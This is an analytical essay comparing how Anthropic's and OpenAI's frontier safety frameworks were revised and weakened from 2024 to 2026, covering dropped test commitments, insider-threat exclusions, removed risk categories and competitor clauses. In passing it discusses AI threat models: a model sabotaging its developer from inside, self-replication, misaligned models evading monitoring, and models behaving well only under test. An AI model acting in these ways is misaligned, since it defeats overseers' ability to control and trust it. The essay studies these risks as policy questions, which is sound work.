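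Anthropic weakened the promise in two steps. In version 2.0, it still promised to add the ASL-4 thresholds and to check any ASL-3 model against them, but it moved the deadline from before training to before deployment and dropped the commitment to define warning-sign tests in advance. The October changelog does not list these changes, although version 2.0 also committed Anthropic to recording any differences from the previous text.

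Anthropic took the second step in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" its commitment to define the next level's tests by the time it developed models at the current level. It said that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups, so tying them to levels added needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, and to add any that those safeguards would be too weak for.

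This explanation has some merit. By 2025, the thresholds no longer matched the levels. A model that could help novices with weapons needed ASL-3 security and ASL-3 limits on its use, whereas one that could automate a junior researcher's work needed ASL-3 security and a written case about the risk that it would pursue goals of its own, so "an ASL-3 model" no longer had a clear meaning. But this supports rewording the commitment more than dropping it. Anthropic could have kept the substance of the promise by agreeing to publish tests for the next threshold in each subject before training a model that reached the current one.

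Version 2.1 also added two higher thresholds. A model crosses the first, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it could raise a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards at that point but had not yet described them. The second came from splitting the AI research threshold in two, so that automating a junior researcher and dramatically speeding up AI progress became separate levels. In October, Anthropic had expected either ability to require protection against theft by states. After the split, it called for that protection only at the higher level and required ASL-3 security for automating a junior researcher.

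### The dispute over disclosure

Few people outside Anthropic seem to have discussed the dropped promise until the day the company released Opus 4. That day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic was treating the new model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4, which it had promised in 2023 to do. Anthropic had nevertheless said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards.

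An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the safety levels meant. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Garrison Lovely, who wrote the article, included this response but replied that the original promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which were still missing. He clarified that the company's web page on past versions did not highlight the change, but that a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page did discuss it. One reader asked him to also make clear that Anthropic had recorded the change in its changelog and replaced the commitment with another.

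The documents support parts of both accounts. Anthropic's version 2.1 included an explicit changelog entry more than seven weeks before the article appeared. But the company's web page summarises version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds without mentioning the old promise it replaced. The page links a marked-up comparison for version 2.2 but not for version 2.1, so a reader had to reach the last page of the policy to learn that the promise was gone. The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 was also incomplete, because version 2.0 still contained a weaker form of the promise.

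Lovely also asked what a commitment is worth if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic cannot simply rewrite the policy at any time, and pointed to the roles of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely noted that the trust appeared to be behind schedule. According to TIME, it was due to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total. Outsiders can infer from the board's approval that the company made the change deliberately, but not whether the change was a good one.

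Version 2.1 does worse than version 2.0 on timing, because Anthropic dropped its promise to write ASL-4 tests at about the time they were falling due. It did so 52 days before releasing the first model to which the promise would have applied, and the 2023 deadline fell even earlier, during training. By then the company was expecting ASL-3 models. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic began putting the safeguards in place before any model needed them, because it thought upcoming models were increasingly likely to need them.

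The change eroded a planning safeguard, and the loss of protection was moderate. By the time Opus 4 was released, the ASL-4 thresholds existed in outline and Anthropic had carried out some kind of check against them. But the public lost a set of tests, fixed in advance, that it could have used to judge the claim that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. The new thresholds tighten the policy on the same dangers, which counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic's stated reason for the change concerned how to organise the policy, and it cited no evidence from testing and did not mention rivals. Writing the tests would have taken scarce expert time and might have delayed training, so Anthropic could have saved considerable time by not writing them, though nobody outside the company can tell how far the work had got. Competition may have motivated the change, or Anthropic may simply have found that a promise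 made in 2023 was harder to keep than it had looked.

### May 2025: which insiders the security standard covers

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote that limits how far its ASL-3 security standard has to protect a model's weights from theft by the company's own employees. The standard is meant to make the weights highly protected against most would-be thieves, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies as well as employees.

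Until then, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually capable staff whom a foreign state had recruited or coerced. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised controls against "basic" insider risk and excluded both sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. "Sophisticated" now covered anyone who had permanent access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, largely regardless of skill. A basic insider was someone without such access.

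The old wording was vague, so some of the entries for the period before the change are a matter of interpretation.

| Employee who tries to steal the weights | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An office worker with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| An engineer who can request temporary access and wants to sell the weights | Probably covered | Excluded |
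| A researcher with permanent access whom a criminal gang is blackmailing | Probably covered | Excluded |
| An office worker of ordinary ability whom a foreign state has recruited | Probably covered | Excluded |
| A highly capable researcher whom a foreign state has recruited | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that trigger the standard, and both reasons remain in the changelog in version 3.0 of the policy. For weapons, Anthropic argued that the main danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. On this reasoning, the relatively few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk. For AI research, it argued that the danger generally does not depend on theft, because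 the concern is a model that sabotages the company from inside.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published a detailed criticism on 23 May, the day after the release. He doubted that the change was as minor as Anthropic suggested, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees were in the excluded group. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. Greenblatt thought that if the term covers any way of working with the weights beyond a tightly restricted interface, the excluded group could be a large share of the technical staff.

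He also questioned whether the standard still protected against outsiders. Organised criminals often get into a company through an employee's hacked account. If the controls cannot stop an engineer from taking the weights, they may not stop a criminal who has taken over the engineer's computer. Employees also lose a simple way to check security themselves, which is to ask how easily they could steal the weights.

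On weapons, Greenblatt partly accepted Anthropic's reasoning and thought a fairly low bar was defensible. But a thief may want the weights for other reasons, such as their commercial value, and the unguarded model could then spread to large numbers of people, which is the situation Anthropic described. Anthropic's argument about small numbers of employees works if the thief keeps the model private, but it is much weaker if one theft puts the weights on the internet.

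Greenblatt objected more strongly to the reason about AI research. He argued that a model that can do a junior researcher's job could speed up the work of whoever has it, including a less careful company or a hostile state. He added that ASL-3 security has to be enough for every model between that threshold and the next one. He estimated that Anthropic might not have to move to ASL-4 security until AI made research about five times as fast.

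Anthropic's earlier text supports his objection. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that automating a junior researcher could lead to rapid and unpredictable advances, and that it expected to need protection against theft by states. Seven months later, it excluded insiders on the grounds that theft hardly matters at this level. Anthropic may have had good reasons for changing its mind, but it gave none in the changelog. It is also unclear why the policy still required ASL-3 security for such models if theft matters so little.

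### Was Anthropic complying before the change?

Greenblatt's most serious point was that Anthropic might have breached its policy in the weeks before 14 May. The policy required ASL-3 security once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. If the security it had ready met the new standard but not the old one, it might have been in breach until it changed the footnote. He suspected this because he saw no other obvious reason to change the rule then. He did not claim to know that a breach had occurred, and he listed several ways Anthropic could have complied.

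Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. The policy allowed interim protections that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network built for that purpose. Anthropic might also have deleted any copies outside secure storage until the new text took effect. Or a security review that the policy did not require might have found a weakness at the last minute, and Anthropic might have protected the weights in some other way in the meantime. Greenblatt also mentioned that Anthropic could technically have reached its decision about the model only after 14 May, at most eight days before release. He hoped this was not the explanation, since delaying a test until a rule had been relaxed would be especially bad.

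Anthropic may also have read "most insider risk" narrowly all along and put that reading into words only when the standard was about to apply. The phrase could mean many things, and the policy left it to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive to interpret unintended ambiguities and clarify them at the next update. In that case Anthropic did not breach the policy as it understood it, although outsiders would still have expected more protection than they got. Anthropic started work on the safeguards early, so it probably did not neglect them altogether, but the early start does not show which employees they could stop.

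Greenblatt did not regard a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4 as a very big deal. He credited Anthropic with publishing its changes and judged that other developers had worse security commitments. But he worried that people outside the company could not check any of this, and that they still would not be able to when the stakes were higher.

Of the three revisions, version 2.2 most clearly reduced protection. The standard now covered fewer potential thieves for a model with the same abilities, and Anthropic tightened nothing in return. The timing is also the most suggestive, because the rule was about to apply, or already applied, to a finished model. Anthropic disclosed this change better than the one in March. It described the exclusion accurately on its web page, though as "a minor revision", and linked to a marked-up comparison.

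The evidence does not establish Anthropic's motive. Anthropic justified the change by its view of the threats and published no figures, such as the number of employees with access. It did not mention competitors, and it did not give competition as a reason for a revision until version 3.0 in February 2026. Guarding weights against the people who work with them every day can be expensive, and it can also slow research in a company trying to keep up with its rivals. For instance, a second person may have to check every command that a researcher runs. If Anthropic faced that kind of expense or delay, race pressure is a reasonable explanation for the change. If it already had such controls, or could have added them with little expense or delay, it becomes more likely that Anthropic was correcting wording that had promised too much.

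## Changing what a framework covers: OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

Anthropic's revisions mostly changed how strictly the company would guard against a given danger. OpenAI also changed which dangers its framework covered when it replaced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with version 2 on 15 April 2025. Shortly afterwards, it launched its reasoning model o3, the first model it released under version 2.

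| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers to test for | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy; a search for "unknown unknowns" | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical, with scores before and after safeguards | High and Critical, based on the model's abilities |
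| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower | At High, only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is high or lower | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
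| Fine-tuned models | Tests on versions trained for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning for tests if, for example, OpenAI will release the weights |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Final decision | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule | The same |

OpenAI listed twelve changes in an appendix. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the list was incomplete. OpenAI had presented it only as a list of key changes, but several of the omitted changes reduced what the company had promised.

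### Five criteria for tracking a danger

OpenAI now tests for a danger routinely, and sets thresholds for it, only if the danger meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the model's ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
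- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021, at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI puts some dangers that fail these criteria on a research list. It promises to study how the harm could happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. It sets no High or Critical threshold for these dangers, so a dangerous test result does not automatically delay a release.

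OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list mainly because it cannot measure the risk well. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so a company cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. OpenAI also pointed to physical barriers, such as the need to obtain fissile material. These barriers reduce the danger, although the difficulty of measuring it does not. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons. Mowshowitz, who disliked much of the rewrite, said he could live with this change.

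Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model capable of autonomous replication, meaning it could survive and copy itself "in the wild" with minimal human instruction, counted as Critical. OpenAI could not develop such a model further until safeguards had reduced the risk. In version 2, OpenAI moved this ability to the research list because its account of how the harm would happen was "not yet sufficiently mature". It says a potential response is to make replication a tracked category, so it might write the rule only after discovering the ability. Mowshowitz thought the danger was already close, citing a new benchmark, RepliBench. Anthropic had relaxed its own rule on self-copying six months earlier. The two companies may have honestly reached the same conclusion about the risk, but neither published the evidence for it.

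OpenAI kept another part of the old autonomy category, the ability to speed up AI research, because it considered that risk plausible, new and potentially irreversible. But it raised the threshold for the Critical level. In 2023, a model reached that level if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. Under the 2025 version, a model must either be a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks. At that pace, Mowshowitz calculated, about three generations would pass before anyone could confirm that a model had met the second condition. OpenAI calls that condition a lagging indicator, so an early warning would have to come from the first.

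OpenAI removed the "unknown unknowns" category without listing the change. An unknown danger cannot meet the five criteria, since nobody has yet identified how it would cause harm. Mowshowitz objected that the category was meant to prepare for threats before anyone could describe them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies' safety practices, welcomed the removal. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

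### Why persuasion disappeared

OpenAI's April 2025 framework left persuasion off even the research list. In 2023, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI had told the US Senate that persuasion was one of four priority areas of catastrophic risk. The 2023 framework rated a model medium if it was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, high if it matched a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In that framework's first worked example, OpenAI would hold back a model with high persuasive ability until safeguards reduced the risk to medium, and would protect its weights from foreign disinformation groups.

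OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the category did not fit its definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. It did not go through the five criteria one by one.

Plausibility and novelty do not seem to rule persuasion out. Propaganda is old, but a model that could argue individually with millions of people at almost no cost would be new in scale and price. Measurement is more difficult. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports an anonymous AI safety researcher's view that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with weapons or hacking. But OpenAI had sketched nine measures in 2023, such as comparing how far articles by a model and by people changed readers' political views, and testing whether a model's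 phishing emails could get employees to hand over their login details. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI had rated its o1 model medium for persuasion, so it had some way of testing for it.

The remaining criteria are severity and permanence. A manipulated election might not kill thousands of people, although OpenAI had described the most persuasive models as a weapon for controlling nation-states. Mowshowitz thought persuasion could technically be excluded only because harm had to be instantaneous or irremediable, and a society can correct false beliefs over time. He objected that people influenced by a very persuasive model might not want to correct them. This objection is strong for a model at the old critical level, but weaker for one that only matches a skilled campaigner, because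 opponents can still argue back.

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The anonymous researcher thought this reasonable, and Stein-Perlman agreed with removing the category, though he was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children or people under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.

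These critics did not mention that the substitutes would also fail to restrain a disinformation group that had stolen the weights, which was the threat in OpenAI's own example. Investigations begin after release, and terms of service bind only people who use OpenAI's products.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It competes with OpenAI for the same customers, so competition evidently did not force every company to leave the subject out of its framework. The addition also makes it harder to argue that nobody could write a usable threshold.

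OpenAI later brought harmful manipulation back into its documents, though in a weaker form. Its Frontier Governance Framework, the legal-compliance document of May 2026, lists manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but sets graded risk levels only for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

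### Is the new release rule weaker?

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models. This overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

Both the 2023 rule and version 2 let OpenAI release a model with a dangerous ability if it has safeguards. Suppose a model could teach a novice to grow a known pathogen. Under the 2023 rule, its risk was high before safeguards. OpenAI could train it to refuse, repeat the tests and release it if the score fell to medium, meaning that it gave useful help only to experts. OpenAI could also limit access to trusted users. Under version 2, the model remains at High however often it refuses, but OpenAI can release it once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

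The new rule provides a better test of safeguards. Stein-Perlman considered the old method totally inadequate because a model may refuse a plain request but comply when jailbroken. OpenAI also called the old method flawed. Under the 2023 text, staff had to look for the "worst known case" after adding safeguards, so they could have tried jailbreaks, but version 2 requires a separate check of how well each safeguard works.

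However, the new rule defines less clearly what counts as safe enough. OpenAI's old framework defined medium risk for every danger, but the new one does not specify how much remaining risk counts as "sufficiently" minimised. Stein-Perlman remarked that this requirement is almost uninformative, since minimising the risk sufficiently would be enough for any dangerous ability. He also found it unclear whether a model reaches High in biology by helping 0.01% of novices or all of them.

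Mowshowitz called the change both "a rather large retreat" and "not a functional change". He explains that OpenAI had not previously described how it would reduce a high risk, so readers could hope that it would have to remove the dangerous ability itself. Version 2 ended that hope. But the 2023 text had already named refusals and restricted access as possible safeguards, so readers had expected something that OpenAI never promised. The change matters mainly because an outsider would now find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken its rule.

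Coggins and colleagues are more critical. They sorted passages of version 2 by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and found that it requests some evaluation in only three of 24 areas of AI risk and demands none. They argue that by dropping the medium level, OpenAI encourages the release of models with medium capabilities. Their study shows how little version 2 guarantees, but they did not analyse the previous version. OpenAI already allowed releases at medium in 2023, and its chief executive could overrule the safety advisers then too. The public did lose a way to see when a model moved from low to medium, before it reached a threshold.

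OpenAI also changed some of the thresholds. A model that enabled anyone, even without training, to make a known biological weapon used to be rated Critical. It is now rated High, so it no longer triggers a halt in development. OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which once required a model to find and exploit flaws in all software projects and now requires it to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

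### The change missing from the list

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the list of changes omitted a cut in the testing of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a particular subject or task. Adler wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments". He added that he was happy overall to see an update and that it had probably taken a lot of work.

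In 2023, OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. In section 3.1 of version 2, OpenAI promises only to test a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings. It also says that testers should match their methods to the access attackers will have, such as by fine-tuning a model whose weights it will release. Staff may need some fine-tuning to stop a model refusing, but that mainly reveals abilities the model already has. Version 2 no longer calls for training a model to be better at making weapons when OpenAI does not plan to release the weights.

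Section 3.2 covers changes to a model after its first assessment. If OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune a model, it must reassess the model when the old reports no longer reasonably apply. According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned from one below the High capability level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly.

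Adler's complaint that OpenAI no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models is therefore slightly too broad, but he was right about the omission. In the relevant entry, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities but does not mention fine-tuning.

Outsiders can fine-tune a model kept on OpenAI's servers only if OpenAI lets them, but a thief who had the weights would not need permission. In 2023, OpenAI decided how well to protect a model's weights based on its risk before safeguards, including the results from fine-tuned versions. Suppose a model falls just short of the High threshold but would reach it after a week of extra training in biology. The old tests should have revealed this and led to stronger security. Under version 2, OpenAI might never run that test, and the model would then be easier to steal.

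Stein-Perlman says that OpenAI had ignored its promises on fine-tuning and independent audits. If so, the rewrite removed two protections that OpenAI had not put into practice. He called the new wording on outside testing weaker but more honest.

The list of changes also doesn't mention the audits or the rule requiring tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. If a model's effective compute grew from 10 units to 80 during training, the old rule would have required about three rounds of tests, whereas OpenAI can now wait until shortly before release unless its forecasts suggest a severe risk earlier. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, and needed automated tests that could keep up. This is a good reason to stop relying on compute alone, but a weaker reason to drop it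 as a trigger. OpenAI did extend testing to important agents that it uses only internally, and to existing models when it significantly changes how people can use them.

OpenAI also reduced the board's role. In 2023, it said that leadership would consult the board when choosing members of the Safety Advisory Group, and that the board would receive a monthly report on risks. Version 2 contains neither promise, though the board keeps its power to overrule.

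### What OpenAI added

Stein-Perlman called version 2 "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate" overall. He thought OpenAI was reasoning more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. The main example is the new Safeguards Reports, for which OpenAI has to decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and how good the result must be. It might measure how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can create before anyone notices.

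He also praised the attention to misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The 2023 version had addressed this danger in a single sentence, which covered only Critical models. Under version 2, a model that reaches High for cyberattacks needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. Without them, such a model might break through the monitoring OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

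The safeguards may not be strong enough. OpenAI can argue that a model cannot act alone, that its values or obedience to instructions would prevent harm, that overseers would catch it, or that its access is too limited. Stein-Perlman objected that any one of these arguments might be enough, and that good behaviour in tests is poor evidence about a model that could behave well only when tested. He and Mowshowitz also criticised OpenAI for not requiring the same protection when a model reaches High for self-improvement.

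The halt for Critical models is a clearer rule than the old one, under which OpenAI could continue development if safeguards brought the risk down to high. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would end such a halt for any type of danger. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that a rewrite was in progress, two weeks before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical model.

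Most of the critics in Goldman and Kahn's article focused on what OpenAI had removed, or on a new section that allows it to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. Stein-Perlman was less troubled by the removals, partly because he did not believe OpenAI had kept the old promises. He compared the new text with what OpenAI had actually done, which makes the text's improvements look larger.

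### The six tests, change by change

| Change | Less protection for the same ability? | Did the old rule apply to o3? | Reason given | On the list of changes? | What OpenAI tightened in exchange | Likely saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping persuasion | Yes | Yes, it required a test | Does not fit the definition of severe harm | Yes | Nothing comparable | Tests, and perhaps a delayed release |
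| Moving nuclear and radiological risks | Somewhat | Yes, it required a test | Classified knowledge and physical barriers | Yes | A promise of research | Some tests |
| Moving autonomous replication | Yes | Yes, it required a test | Immature understanding of the threat | Yes | A promise of research | Perhaps a future halt |
| New release rule | Unclear | Probably with little effect | Flaws in the old method | Yes | Safeguards Reports | Perhaps time on borderline cases |
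| Fewer tests of fine-tuned models | Yes | Yes | Tests should match attackers' access | No | More detail on other test methods | Specialised versions for each danger |
| No fixed tests during training | Yes | Mostly before the rewrite | None specific to this rule | No | Tests of internal agents | Several rounds of tests |
| Optional outside checks | Yes | Yes, but with no fixed schedule | None | No | Nothing comparable | Auditors' fees and staff time |

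The release rule had little immediate effect because, by OpenAI's account, none of its models was yet capable enough to pose a severe biological or cyber risk, even without safeguards. But OpenAI expected to have such models soon, and so to need the rule. The Safeguards Reports add work to a release, so a wish to move faster is unlikely to explain that part of the rewrite.

Race pressure is a more plausible explanation for the changes to the testing rules. OpenAI said it shifted to automated tests because releases were coming faster, and each of the three cuts in testing and outside checks could save time or effort on every major model. But if Stein-Perlman is right that OpenAI had never carried out the fine-tuned tests or the audits, dropping them saved no time on o3. The company may have wanted to stop promising work it did not do, but that would not explain why it left those cuts off its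 list.

OpenAI publicly weakened its framework by dropping persuasion. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. OpenAI's o1 was already rated medium for persuasion, the highest rating at which the old framework allowed release. No published result suggests that o3 would have scored high, so the timing does not show that OpenAI removed the category to release that model. But under the old framework, OpenAI would have had to hold back any later model that scored high on persuasion until it had better safeguards. After April 2025, it no longer had to assess its models for that risk.

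## Making safeguards depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also included a competitor clause, which lets a company change its safeguards in response to what rival developers do. Anthropic had a narrow one from the start and widened it in 2024. A company with such a clause says openly that it might do less because of its rivals, so outsiders don't have to infer this from the timing of a change or the savings from it. These clauses began as exceptions for emergencies, but in February 2026 Anthropic reorganised its whole policy around the same reasoning.

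### An exception for emergencies

When METR introduced safety frameworks in 2023, it foresaw that they could increase the danger if careful companies slowed down and careless ones did not. It therefore suggested an escape clause, which *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Holden Karnofsky, 2026) reproduces. The clause would let a developer keep building more powerful models if it thought the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive campaigning for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of frameworks, and he led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

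Anthropic's first exception was narrower. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in a case where AI would help to do so. This exception was close to self-defence and would not have covered an ordinary rival with a better chatbot and weaker safeguards.

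In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a much broader footnote. It might now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor, and Anthropic's AI no longer had to be useful against it. Anthropic now argued that its own models would add little to a risk that already existed. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate, but it did not promise to stay safer than the rival.

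None of the eleven entries in Anthropic's changelog for October 2024 mentions the broader exception, and few readers seem to have noticed it. This mattered later, when people argued about whether Anthropic had ever firmly promised to pause.

### OpenAI's clause, step by step

OpenAI put its version in section 4.3 of the April 2025 framework, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies only if another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in one of the categories OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must also be able to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. Anthropic's footnote, by comparison, also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold.

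If all this is true, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen and will answer almost any question about that pathogen. OpenAI could then relax its biological safeguards, for instance by letting more users past its filters. It could not relax its cyber safeguards, because the rival's lapse was in biology. It also could not remove its biological safeguards altogether, keep the change secret or skip tests of what its own model can do. If the rival's model were equally capable but well protected, OpenAI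 could not use the clause, even if it were losing many customers.

Goldman and Kahn made the clause sound looser than it is when they reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. For the clause to apply, the rival must also have weaker safeguards, and OpenAI would still have to protect its own model better than the rival does. But the reporters were right that a competitor's conduct could now reduce the protection OpenAI required, and that the clause extends to the Critical level. OpenAI does not explain how the clause would apply at that level, where the rule is to halt development.

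The conditions are also weaker than they look. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has confirmed the facts and whether the added risk is small. The first condition also covers only the risk that OpenAI adds. If a rival's unprotected model created a 10% yearly chance of a severe attack, and each other company that relaxed its safeguards added one percentage point, each could call its own addition small, but five of them would raise the chance to 15%.

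The third condition requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival, which sets a low floor. If OpenAI's protection rates 8 out of 10 and the careless rival's rates 2, OpenAI could go down to 3 and still be more protective. OpenAI included the condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and it does stop OpenAI from matching or undercutting the rival, but how far OpenAI may lower its protection still depends on the least careful developer.

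Section 4.2 has attracted less attention than section 4.3, but it may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, section 4.2 has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, taking into account public evidence about their safeguards. A careless rival can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking section 4.3. OpenAI does not promise to announce this comparison or to keep its safeguards better than the rival's, though the comparison might appear, possibly in summary, in the reasoning it promises to publish for major releases.

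### How other companies worded it

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. The framework has no trigger or list of conditions. This gives Google DeepMind more freedom than section 4.3 gives OpenAI, since it does not have to confirm anything about a particular rival or announce that it is doing less.

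Under Meta's framework, published the same month, rivals matter earlier, when Meta decides whether a model reaches a risk threshold. The test is whether the model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If another company's model already makes the attack possible, Meta can argue that its own model does not reach the threshold, in which case Meta has no safeguards to relax. OpenAI avoided this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can change how OpenAI handles a dangerous model but not whether OpenAI classifies it as dangerous.

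| Policy | What a rival must do | What the company may then do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Act so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions | AI must help to stop the rival |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
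| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopt similar protocols | Not adopt some of its own | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Adjust safeguards against the same danger | Little added risk, public notice, stay above the rival |

### Anthropic drops the pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Under earlier versions, it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Otherwise, under the original text, Anthropic would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Version 3.0 contains no such general promise. The competitor clause had let Anthropic depart from a strict rule if others did not follow it, whereas Anthropic now starts from a looser rule and promises to tighten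 it if others are careful too or if it has a clear lead.

Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. The two lists are nearly the same for models that can help a novice make known chemical or biological weapons, because Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. They differ more as the danger grows. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not cause catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4, the second-highest of the security levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself promises only ambitious research projects on security, central records of its AI development that it can search for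 signs of trouble, and better testing of its models and safeguards.

Anthropic also removed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to automate a junior researcher's work, along with the written case it had required for models at that level. It added sabotage by a model with access to important systems to its list of dangers, and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons without explaining why.

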